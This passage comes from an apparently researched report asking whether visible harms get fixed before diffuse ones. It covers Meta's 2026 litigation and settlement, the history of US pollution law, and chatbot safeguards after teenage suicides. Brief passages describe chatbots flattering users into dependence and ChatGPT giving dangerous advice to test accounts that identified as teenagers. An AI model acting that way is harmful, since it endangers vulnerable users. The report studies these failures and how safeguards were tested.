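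A New Mexico judge then ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million to treat young people (Michigan Public, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). The judge compared Meta to a polluting factory. Under the public nuisance theory, it doesn't matter that other platforms also contributed to the problem, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

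The New Mexico case, however, involved a much more visible harm as well as a diffuse one. The jury also found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. That part of the case may have made jurors less sympathetic to the company on the rest.

#### The settlement with the states

The largest case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 and settled eight days later. Reports put the settlement at either $17 billion or $18 billion, but Meta will not necessarily have to pay either amount.

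| Outcome in 2026 | Amount for Meta | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict (March) | About $4.2 million | Under appeal |
| New Mexico jury penalty (March) | $375 million | Imposed by the jury |
| New Mexico nuisance order (August) | $567 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| Settlement with the states (August) | $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion on conditions | Approved by a federal judge |
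| Separate agreement with Texas (August) | Up to $1 billion | Agreed |

The Texas agreement accounts for most of the gap between $17 billion and $18 billion. Roughly $5 billion of the main settlement depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety features and making their own payments. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. The judge approved the deal on the day the parties announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

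Meta had a clear financial reason to settle. It calculated that a loss at trial could have brought penalties of up to $1.4 trillion, close to the value of the company. That number may be inflated, because Meta had an interest in making the states' demands look absurd. But even a 1% chance of losing $1.4 trillion has an expected cost of $14 billion, more than the guaranteed part of the settlement.

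Meta can also afford the payments. Its revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to PBS, so the guaranteed amount comes to about 0.6% of that revenue a year for ten years. Its shares rose by about 2% on the morning of the settlement. *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) reports that the shares had fallen by only half a percent after the New Mexico order.

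### What Meta has to change

The design changes may matter more than the money. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which again only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default
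- no display of how many likes a post has received
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that an algorithm hasn't personalised

Meta must also improve how it detects children's accounts and pay for an independent auditor who reports to the states. These changes apply to every teenager using the product in the states covered, rather than only in one kind of emergency, so they count as mitigation of a diffuse harm. They are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that companies leave such harms unaddressed, but fit the weak claim much better, since almost five years passed between the leak and the settlement.

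Meta had considered some of these fixes long before. Massachusetts alleged in its own lawsuit that Instagram suspended cosmetic surgery filters in 2019 after public criticism, and that Zuckerberg rejected a permanent ban in 2020 because users wanted the filters. If so, the company knew about the concern and had a fix available, but lacked a strong enough reason to give up a popular feature.

The ban on showing like counts may do little good, because Instagram had already tested a similar change and found no benefit to well-being. A strict time limit is more promising, but teenagers could move to another app, which would leave them no better off and Meta with fewer users. The settlement therefore tightens the limit to one hour and extends the night block if other platforms agree to similar terms. The conditional $5 billion also gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

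New Mexico's order has similar aims but is less likely to achieve them. It limits under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and requires warnings on the platforms. PBS points out that the order applies only within the state and sets no deadline for Meta to comply.

### How much harm does social media do?

Researchers have argued for years about how large the harm is, and the evidence is more mixed than the verdicts might suggest, so the settlement amount can't be used to measure it.

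*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) blames smartphones and social media for a rise in adolescent mental illness, thinks such averages hide the harm because they combine social media with television and girls with boys. He argues that the association is considerably stronger for girls who use social media heavily. His critics reply that depression may instead lead teenagers to spend more time online. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in late 2023 that research had not shown that social media changed adolescents' health across the population.

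Experiments can help establish cause. In a large study led by the economist Hunt Allcott (working paper, 2025), people who gave up Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 US election reported a small improvement in their emotional state, of 0.06 standard deviations, and those who gave up Instagram reported one of 0.04. The participants were adults, so the effect on younger teenagers could be larger or smaller. Haidt would add that this experiment misses the main harm, because someone who quits alone still lives among friends who are all online. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, partly avoided this problem by studying Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges, which affected whole campuses at once. They found that it worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations.

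Effects this small can still matter. Suppose 10% of teenagers would be depressed without social media, and social media lowers every teenager's mood by 0.05 standard deviations. If moods follow a normal distribution, the share with depression rises to about 10.9%, or roughly 180,000 extra cases among 20 million teenagers. Both sides could therefore be right about the data and still disagree about whether the problem is serious.

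### California's law and the objection to it

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a set of bills on children's internet use (CalMatters, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The social media law targets features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the package also limits chatbot sessions. A 2024 California law had already restricted personalised feeds for children whose parents hadn't consented. The legislature was responding to a pattern of use rather than a single disaster, although by then it could cite the leak, the verdicts and the settlement.

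The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes laws of this kind. In a brief against the 2024 law, it argued that young people have a constitutional right to use social media, including its personalised feeds, to speak, learn and find others like themselves. Its other main objection is that these laws threaten privacy. Platforms must find out who is a teenager in order to treat teenagers differently, so adults may also have to prove their age, and some will lose the ability to read and speak anonymously. Some harsh critics of the industry have similar worries about the lawsuits. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but cautions readers against celebrating its defeat.

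In September 2025, a federal appeals court upheld most of the 2024 law but blocked its like-count provision on free speech grounds. Meta has since agreed in a settlement to hide like counts from teenagers, so a settlement can sometimes secure a fix that a legislature can't impose.

The privacy objection seems harder to answer. When a harm has a known victim, a company can often fix it by changing how it treats that person or others at similar risk. Nobody can say which teenagers social media is hurting, so a law has to restrict all of them, including the many who are fine and those who depend on it for support they can't get at home. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how large social media's average effect on teenagers is, which researchers still dispute.

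## Environmental disasters, slow pollution and the laws that followed

Several of the best-known pollution laws in the United States followed a disaster within about two years, which is consistent with the claim about visible harms. But governments have also acted on diffuse harms without a disaster to prompt them, as when they took lead out of petrol and phased out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer.

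### Four disasters and the laws they prompted

An oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out on 28 January 1969 and leaked more than 3.2 million gallons of crude oil in ten days, according to NOAA's *How a Disaster Changed the Face of Ocean Conservation*. Dead seals and dolphins washed ashore. New federal policies made the operators of offshore platforms liable for unlimited clean-up costs and for penalties of up to $35 million, the Los Angeles Times' *The environmental disaster that changed California* (2017) reports. By the end of the year Congress had passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects. California passed a stronger version of the law in 1970, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Commemorating a Major Environmental Disaster*.

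The oil spill's location contributed to the political response. Peter Alagona, a professor of environmental studies, told Michigan Public (2019) that Santa Barbara was home to many wealthy Republicans who had helped elect President Nixon. A spill of the same size on a poorer coast might have prompted a weaker response.

Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, shows how a harm that builds up over decades can turn into an event. Industry had dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there in the 1940s and 1950s, and by the 1970s residents were complaining of miscarriages and birth defects. In May 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded from air samples that vapours in the basements were a serious health threat, according to the University at Buffalo's *Love Canal Chronologies*. On 2 August the state declared an emergency and ordered pregnant women and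 children under two to leave. Five days later President Carter declared the first federal emergency over a man-made environmental disaster, which helped pay to move 239 families.

Love Canal also had organised victims. Several hundred families joined the residents' association within 48 hours of its founding, and it eventually represented more than 90% of the area, according to the Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight Love Canal* (2022). The EPA gives these residents much of the credit for the Superfund law of December 1980, which set up a fund to clean up toxic waste nationwide.

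The third disaster happened in Bhopal, India, where a Union Carbide plant leaked a toxic gas in December 1984 that killed more than 2,000 people almost at once. The following August, a smaller leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law requiring companies to tell communities which hazardous chemicals they kept nearby. The law also created a public record of routine toxic emissions, so the sudden accidents led the government to start tracking a diffuse harm as well.

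The Exxon Valdez spill in March 1989 helped end a long deadlock over oil-spill law. Legislators already had a bill to pass, since the House version dated from eight days before the tanker ran aground, according to NOAA's *30 Years Ago*. Mulkern's *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill* (2010) recounts that both parties, the industry and environmental groups all agreed that the country needed a law, yet passing one still took about a year and a half. Reconciling the House and Senate versions took nine of those months, according to Alyeska Pipeline's *1990*. The switch to double-hulled tankers, one of the law's main safeguards, took another 25 years, according to E&E News' *30 years later, Exxon Valdez’s legacy still gushes*.

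#### Did the disasters change votes?

Some of these laws might have passed anyway, since concern about pollution was already rising. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, looked for changes in how individual members of the House of Representatives voted after disasters. He studied 380 environmental votes from 1973 to 2002, 15 of which came soon after Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez. He compared each member's votes on these 15 with the same member's votes on other environmental bills in the same year.

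On average, members were about five percentage points less likely to take the environmentalist side after a disaster. Kahn attributes the drop to committed environmentalists using the occasion to propose tougher bills. Sponsors of the post-disaster bills took the environmentalist side in 73% of their votes, compared with 57% for other sponsors, and the drop nearly disappears after adjusting for this difference.

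The average covers large differences between disasters. Members were 15 points more likely to support the environmentalist side on Love Canal bills, but 27 points less likely on Chernobyl bills. Disasters appear to bring bills to a vote more reliably than they change members' minds, and nuclear accidents seem to have won over very few members. Of the 129 who voted on nuclear companies' liability in both 1975 and 1987, before and after the two nuclear disasters, 25 switched from supporting greater liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way.

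### The river that had burned before

On 22 June 1969, oil and debris on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, Ohio, caught fire. Firefighters controlled the fire within half an hour, and it did about $50,000 of damage. People often credit this fire with leading to the Clean Water Act of 1972. *Perceptions of the Burning River* (Stradling and Stradling, 2008) reports at least nine earlier fires on the river. A fire in 1912 killed five men, and one in 1952 did at least ten times as much damage as the 1969 fire.

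Cleveland's newspapers gave the 1969 Cuyahoga River fire little coverage. One ran five paragraphs on an inside page, according to *Fables of the Cuyahoga* (Adler, 2002). The fire became famous after *Time* magazine described it that August beside a photograph of a boat surrounded by flames. The photograph was from a 1952 fire, because no photographer had reached the 1969 fire before it went out. The issue also happened to sell unusually well because its cover story was Senator Edward Kennedy's fatal car accident at Chappaquiddick, according to Cleveland Magazine's *Smoke Damage*.

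The earlier fires were worse, so the event itself can't explain the attention it got. Adler points to the growth of environmental concern in the late 1960s, which left people looking for symbols. Stradling and Stradling add an economic reason. When many Clevelanders made their living from the docks and factories, they saw a river fire as a threat to business. As those jobs disappeared, people had less reason to put up with the pollution. In Kingdon's terms, the pollution had gone from a condition to a problem, even though the river was probably getting cleaner.

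Cleveland had also started to act before the fire. In 1968 its voters approved a $100 million bond to clean up the river. Adler uses this to question whether federal control was necessary. Stradling and Stradling accept that the water had improved since the 1950s, but they point out that the new sewage work had barely begun and would not have stopped factories from discharging straight into the river.

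### Which problems the EPA worked on

EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987) is an unusually direct test of whether regulators deal with the worst harms first. In 1986 the head of the EPA asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare the problems the agency might address. They identified 31 problems and ranked each by four kinds of risk that remained under existing controls: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and losses such as damaged materials.

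| Problem | EPA staff's ranking | Public concern in polls, 1984–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High |
| Pesticides on food | High or medium | Medium |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems | Low |

Morgenstern (1987), whose office ran the study, reports in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* that the EPA's effort matched public opinion better than it matched these rankings. The agency put a great deal of work into hazardous waste and little into indoor air.

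In EPA Journal (1987), Frederick Allen, one of the staff involved, tried to explain the gap. The risks that the public underrated tended to come from familiar, diffuse sources that had obvious benefits and no easy "scapegoat". Hazardous waste could be blamed on someone, and people hadn't chosen to live with it. In one poll, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to home to threaten their own health.

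This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that visible harms get fixed first because they are worse. The data were so poor that the rankings rested mostly on judgement. The staff deliberately ignored whether people had chosen a risk and whether it fell on them fairly, both reasonable concerns. Morgenstern also warns that some risks looked small because years of regulation had reduced them, although he doesn't think this explains the low ranking of hazardous waste. More importantly, the study left out how easily the EPA could control each risk. Indoor air pollution may have received little effort because it was hard to regulate, and the agency had no clear legal authority over it.

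The GAO, the audit office of Congress, pointed out that the dozen or so laws governing the EPA left it little freedom to move effort towards the greatest risks, so the results don't show that its staff were following the headlines. Public alarm about Love Canal had produced a law and a budget in 1980. As Downs would have expected, the programme outlasted the alarm, and the EPA was still carrying it out in 1987 even though its own experts ranked the problem fairly low.

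### Factory pipes and farm fields

The Clean Water Act regulates traceable pollution more strictly than diffuse pollution. A factory that discharges waste through a pipe needs a permit that limits what it may release, and an inspector can take a sample where the pipe meets the river. Rain that washes fertiliser and manure off a field generally needs no permit. The Act leaves this runoff mainly to the states, which rely heavily on grants and voluntary schemes. Street runoff was also largely unregulated until 1987, when Congress extended permits to the storm drains of larger cities, which end in a pipe.

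Water quality has improved since the Clean Water Act. *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2019) found that the share of waters unsafe for fishing fell by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. But runoff from farms is now the leading cause of damage in the rivers that states have assessed. In 2013 the GAO reported an EPA calculation that, at past rates, restoring all the waters damaged by runoff would take more than a thousand years.

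Legislators have known about farm runoff since they wrote the Act, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. Runoff varies with the weather and comes from a great many farms, and measuring what leaves each one would be expensive. Farmers are also well organised and have a lot to lose from regulation.

Even a visible disaster led to only narrow limits on farm pollution in Ohio. In August 2014 toxic algae, fed largely by farm runoff, contaminated Toledo's water supply, and nearly half a million people couldn't drink their tap water for more than two days. The following year Ohio restricted spreading manure and fertiliser on frozen or waterlogged ground in that part of the state. The rule didn't restrict most other fertiliser use, and the algae have kept coming back. It resembles the narrow exceptions that Uber and other platforms made after public shocks.

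### Lead in petrol

Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning after hallucinations and convulsions. Several places banned leaded petrol, and its maker suspended sales. But in 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed with better protection for workers. The companies had dealt with the highly visible harm to workers, but exhaust fumes went on exposing everybody else to lead for another half-century.

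A change in car design finally helped to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in exhaust pollution such as carbon monoxide, and carmakers met it with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the EPA made large petrol stations sell unleaded fuel from 1974. Separately, it ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all their petrol, on health grounds. The lead industry sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority held that the EPA could act on a significant risk without first proving that lead from petrol had already harmed people, a much lower burden of proof than someone suing over an injury would have faced.

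A national health survey then provided an indicator of exposure by measuring the lead in the blood of nearly 10,000 people between 1976 and 1980. Annest and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980*, reported that the average fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, in step with the amount of lead used in petrol. They checked whether laboratory errors or a change in who took part could explain the fall, and concluded that petrol was the most likely cause. Later analyses found that blood lead also followed seasonal changes in petrol sales, which a slow decline in other sources, such as food cans, would not easily explain.

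*Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels* (Needleman and colleagues, 1979) examined children who had no symptoms of lead poisoning. Those with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests and behaved worse in class. Parents could not have noticed a loss of a few IQ points and traced it to car exhaust.

The Reagan administration considered relaxing the lead limits in 1982. The blood data made this hard to defend, and the EPA tightened the limits instead. In 1985 it ordered a further cut of about 90%, after its economists estimated that the benefits would be about three times the costs, even without counting lower blood pressure in adults. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

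So a government did fix a diffuse harm, and no single victim prompted it. But the first steps depended on a conflict with another technology, and the fix came seventy years after the refinery deaths.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone, the gas that shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that nothing breaks them down near the ground. Molina and Rowland theorized that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

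Nobody had yet observed CFCs depleting ozone, but many Americans gave up spray cans, some manufacturers switched to other propellants, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols. Aerosols had accounted for about half of the country's CFC use. The ban cost little because people could use a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant instead.

After that, progress slowed. Other uses of CFCs grew, and the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in its 1979 report to less than 5% in its 1984 report. DuPont, the largest producer, scaled back its search for substitutes because it no longer expected regulation.

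In May 1985 the British scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. Satellite maps soon showed the "ozone hole" to the public. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later strengthened it to require a complete phase-out, which richer countries largely finished by 1996.

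The ozone hole's influence on the treaty is debatable, though it looks like a focusing event. Countries had already signed a framework agreement in March 1985, two months before the discovery was published. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators deliberately set the hole aside because scientists hadn't yet established its cause. It must still have added to the alarm, and it clearly mattered more to the later phase-out, since by 1988 scientists had tied it to chlorine from CFCs.

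Self-interest also helped. DuPont feared that the United States would regulate CFCs alone and leave foreign competitors free to sell them, so in 1986 it endorsed international limits. It was also better placed than most of its rivals to sell substitutes. The US government had its own reason to support limits, since the EPA estimated that the benefits to Americans were more than a hundred times the costs.

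In early 1987 EPA staff ranked ozone depletion among the greatest risks, but Morgenstern listed it among those that received little effort from the agency. The Montreal Protocol was signed seven months after the ranking. A harm can evidently be a low priority for an agency and still be close to a fix if diplomats and scientists are working on it elsewhere.

### Acid rain

Acid rain came partly from fixing a visible harm. Power companies responded to complaints about local air pollution by building taller chimneys, and the number of US chimneys over 500 feet tall rose from two in 1970 to about 180 in 1985. These chimneys carried sulphur dioxide away from the people complaining, but it came down hundreds of miles away as acid, which killed fish in lakes and damaged forests.

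Terry Davies of the Conservation Foundation explained in EPA Journal that US law had trouble with pollution that crossed state lines because it relied on the states for enforcement, on the assumption that most of the damage would fall in the state that caused it. Ohio had little reason to make its power stations pay to protect lakes in New York.

In 1990 Congress eventually capped sulphur dioxide from power stations at about half the 1980 level. It let companies trade permits, so those that could cut pollution cheaply made more of the cuts. The law also required every large plant to install a monitor in its chimney. By 2007 emissions had fallen below the final cap, partly because low-sulphur coal had become cheaper. The law followed a change in politics rather than a disaster. In 1989 a president who favoured action took office, and a senator from Maine replaced one from coal-producing West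 Virginia as majority leader.

### What the successful cases had in common

| Problem | Regular measurement | Who had to change | Alternative | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Lead in blood | Refiners and a few additive makers | Other ways of refining petrol | Brain damage in children |
| Ozone loss | Ozone over fixed stations | A few dozen chemical companies | Other propellants, later other coolants | Skin cancer |
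| Acid rain | Acidity of lakes, monitors in chimneys | A few hundred power stations | Low-sulphur coal, filters | Dead lakes and forests |
| Farm runoff | Pollution in rivers, rarely traced to a farm | About two million farms | Less fertiliser, planted strips beside rivers | Algae, contaminated water |

Having few producers and a workable alternative seems to matter most. All three successes had both, while farm runoff has too many sources to regulate one by one. Fear of a disease probably helps, but Congress acted on acid rain mainly to protect lakes and forests.

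The case of radon suggests that being able to measure a harm and fearing it aren't enough to bring strong government action when no company produces it. Radon is a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The EPA estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. Householders can test for it cheaply, but no company emits it, so the government has mostly just advised people to test their homes and pay for any repairs themselves.

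Four or five cases can't establish which conditions are necessary, especially because historians remember the successes better than the failures. The successes refute the strong claim that governments leave diffuse harms alone, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that diffuse harms get fixed later, which lead fits particularly well.

### Publishing the numbers

The law that followed Bhopal created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much they release of each of several hundred chemicals, and the EPA publishes the figures by factory. The first figures, published in June 1989, linked a routine, diffuse harm to a specific date and named companies, but did not identify victims.

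Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied 436 companies and found that on the day their emissions data were published, they lost an average of $4.1 million each in share value, compared with what the market's movements would predict. Companies involved in many Superfund sites lost less, presumably because investors already knew that they polluted. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industry did. If these companies' emissions had been unusually high in the first year, though, some of the decline might have happened anyway.

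Total reported releases fell by nearly half in the first decade. Publicity doesn't explain the whole drop, because new air pollution rules and the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer took effect during the same years.

Some of the cuts existed only on paper. In *Phantom Reductions* (1990), the National Wildlife Federation examined factories that had reported some of the largest cuts and found that much of the reduction came from changes in how they estimated or classified their waste. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), De Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. For some chemicals, companies had reported a drop that the readings did not match. According to Kahn, the EPA carried out only 836 inspections in 1993, when about 23,000 factories filed reports.

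### Which conditions might carry over to AI

The most encouraging similarity is that a few companies run the chatbots most people use, so a regulator could reach most users through them, much as the EPA reached drivers through refiners. This approach would work less well for models that anyone can download and run, because the developer can't change a copy it no longer controls.

An indicator like blood lead would be harder to create for dependence on chatbots. Laboratories can measure blood lead in the same way every year, and petrol was its largest source. Researchers would have to measure dependence with questionnaires, and loneliness has many causes. They could still learn from the lead survey, which was useful partly because it ran while exposure was changing. If a company makes its chatbot less flattering for everyone on a particular day, a survey that began before the change could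 show whether dependence falls afterwards.

The biggest difference between these pollution cases and AI harms may be how easily the harmful product can be replaced. Drivers hardly noticed when refiners removed lead, and a roll-on deodorant works about as well as a spray. But users notice how warmly a chatbot talks to them. Some Claude users rated potentially distorting conversations more highly than average, and they might object to a safer version. For epistemic degradation, it isn't clear what the substitute would be.

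Lead came out of petrol partly because it interfered with catalytic converters, which cars needed to comply with existing law. Similarly, an AI company that monitors long conversations for signs of suicide risk could use much of the same system to look for dependence. Regulators might find it easier to extend a safeguard built for a visible harm than to demand a new one for a diffuse harm.

The Clean Water Act is a cautionary example for AI testing. Testing a model's individual replies misses slow harms, much as sampling water at a factory pipe misses runoff.

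A public inventory could help if every large AI company had to publish the same measurements of long-term use. Investors might pay more attention to numbers they can compare across companies than to the general warnings in financial filings. But a company could lower its reported rate of dependence by defining dependence more narrowly, just as factories lowered their reported emissions by reclassifying waste. An outside body would need enough of the underlying data, or its own survey of users, to tell whether the harm had fallen.

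## What companies and governments did after chatbot deaths

Deaths linked to chatbots are among the most visible AI harms, so they test whether visibility gets harms fixed. The deaths of Sewell Setzer III, who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT, have had the most influence on American companies and legislators. In both cases, the company announced new safeguards within about a day of the family's lawsuit. Most of the resulting safeguards concern suicide or apply only to minors, and independent tests have found large gaps in them.

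### Two deaths and what followed

Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, learned of his relationship with a Character.AI persona only after his death, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. She sued the company that October. On 23 October, as the suit became news, Character.AI posted its condolences and described several new safety features. One was a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line when the system detects certain words, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

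In December 2024 two Texas families sued Character.AI over its treatment of an 11-year-old and a 17-year-old, neither of whom had died. The company announced more features the same week, including a separate model for teenagers that its spokesperson described to CBS News as "more conservative".

The biggest change came more than ten months later, on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025). By then a judge had let Garcia's case go ahead and Garcia had testified to the Senate.

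OpenAI moved faster after the Raine lawsuit. It published its list of planned safeguards on the day Raine's parents sued, and introduced parental controls in September. On 16 September it announced a version of ChatGPT with stricter rules for under-18s, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users*. The Senate held a hearing on chatbots that day, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users*. OpenAI added software to predict users' ages in January 2026, and a fuller package, ChatGPT for Teens, in August.

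| Step | Setzer (Character.AI) | Raine (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 28 February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Lawsuit | October 2024 | 26 August 2025 |
| Company's first announcement | 23 October 2024 | 26 August 2025 |
| First new safeguard | Crisis pop-up, October 2024 | Parental controls, September 2025 |
| Largest change for minors | End of open-ended chats, November 2025 | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 |
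| Next California law | Signed October 2025, in force January 2026 | Signed September 2026, main duties from July 2027 |

### Did the fixes follow the harm or the publicity?

Character.AI made its announcement nearly eight months after Setzer's death, and OpenAI made its own more than four months after Raine's. Both announcements came almost as soon as the families sued. The companies appear to have been responding to the lawsuits and headlines rather than to the deaths.

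But Character.AI may have been slow to respond because it didn't know about Setzer's death. If his mother didn't know about the chatbot while he was alive, the company may well have learned of his death from her or her lawyers. In that case, a private letter might have worked as well as a public lawsuit.

Character.AI also started some of the work before the publicity. In a blog post about its new features, reposted as Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*, the company said it had appointed a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy over the previous six months. It announced its model for teenagers a few days after the Texas lawsuit, but the model must have taken longer than that to build. Publicity may have affected when Character.AI announced its safeguards more than when it began work on them.

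OpenAI could have known about the danger to teenagers even if it hadn't heard about a particular death. Garcia's lawsuit, which described a teenager becoming dependent on a chatbot, was national news ten months before the Raines sued OpenAI. The company still had no parental controls when the Raines sued.

Before the Raines sued, a watchdog group set up fake teenage accounts that stated their ages and intentions, and ChatGPT gave them dangerous advice anyway, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. The Raine family also alleges that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious their son's conversations were. OpenAI might reply that Character.AI's product was riskier. In 2025 the child advocacy group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers and considered it relatively safer than chatbots built to imitate characters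 or romantic partners, according to WZID.

So whether a company was named as responsible seems to have mattered, as well as what it knew. OpenAI had much of the information by late 2024, but it introduced parental controls only after a family blamed it. Similarly, the companies that the face analysis audit didn't name lagged behind those it did.

The order of events at Character.AI suggests that legal and political pressure mattered more than bad publicity for its most expensive fix. The company added the pop-up, which was cheap, when the first headlines appeared. It ended open-ended chats for minors, which meant giving up users, only after the court ruling, a federal inquiry and a new California law. That law lets people harmed by a violation seek at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. This is only one company, though, and it may have had other reasons.

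### What the safeguards do, and how well they work

#### Crisis responses

The most basic safeguard is a crisis response. When a user writes about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot should refuse to help them do it, point them to a hotline and encourage them to talk to someone.

By late 2025, companies had improved how their chatbots handled explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025). The assessment, carried out with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where possible. It found that the chatbots still failed systematically on other conditions, including anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis, which Common Sense Media says together affect about 20% of young people. They also did much worse in long conversations than in short ones.

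This is some of the best evidence that companies fix the visible part of a problem first. They had worked on suicide, the harm that had produced the lawsuits. But suicide would also have been the right place to start if they cared only about severity, and an explicit statement about suicide is easier to detect than the gradual onset of an eating disorder.

ChatGPT for Teens allowed a more detailed test. It isn't a separate model, but a set of instructions, filters and features that OpenAI turns on for users it believes to be 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) ran the same prompts before and after the launch on 18 August, more than 4,000 in all. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a hotline varied a great deal by topic:

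| Topic | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Suicide and self-harm had the highest rate in both rounds, while the rates for most other topics fell. Substance use was an exception, so OpenAI hadn't focused only on the subject of the lawsuits.

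The share of replies that offered any resource, whether a hotline, a doctor or a therapist, fell only from 77% to 74%, and the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The clinicians who reviewed the replies thought much of the advice was sound. The two rounds took place at different times, so a change in the underlying model could account for some of the differences. Overall, the launch seems to have made crisis replies less urgent without making their advice much worse.

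#### Parental controls and alerts

OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent creates an account and links it to the teenager's. The parent can then block use at certain hours and change some settings. If the company's systems detect a high-risk situation, they alert the parent by email, text message or push notification. OpenAI initially said the alerts covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and added eating disorders in August 2026.

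Common Sense Media's testers set up more than a dozen new linked accounts and had explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, lasting from a few minutes to an hour. They received no alerts. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. This probably explains some of the failures, though some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

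Alerts did arrive on two older accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account received two alerts across 541 prompts that called for a crisis resource. The first came three hours after the first serious disclosure, and the second came three days after it. After the launch, another account received two alerts across 251 such prompts, both within an hour of testing on the topic. The testers concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying messages than on how serious any one message is. This is a guess based on only four alerts. If it is right, a teenager who has only used ChatGPT for homework could disclose a crisis without the parent being alerted.

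Many families will never link their accounts. Common Sense Media says parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't use them.

#### Age checks

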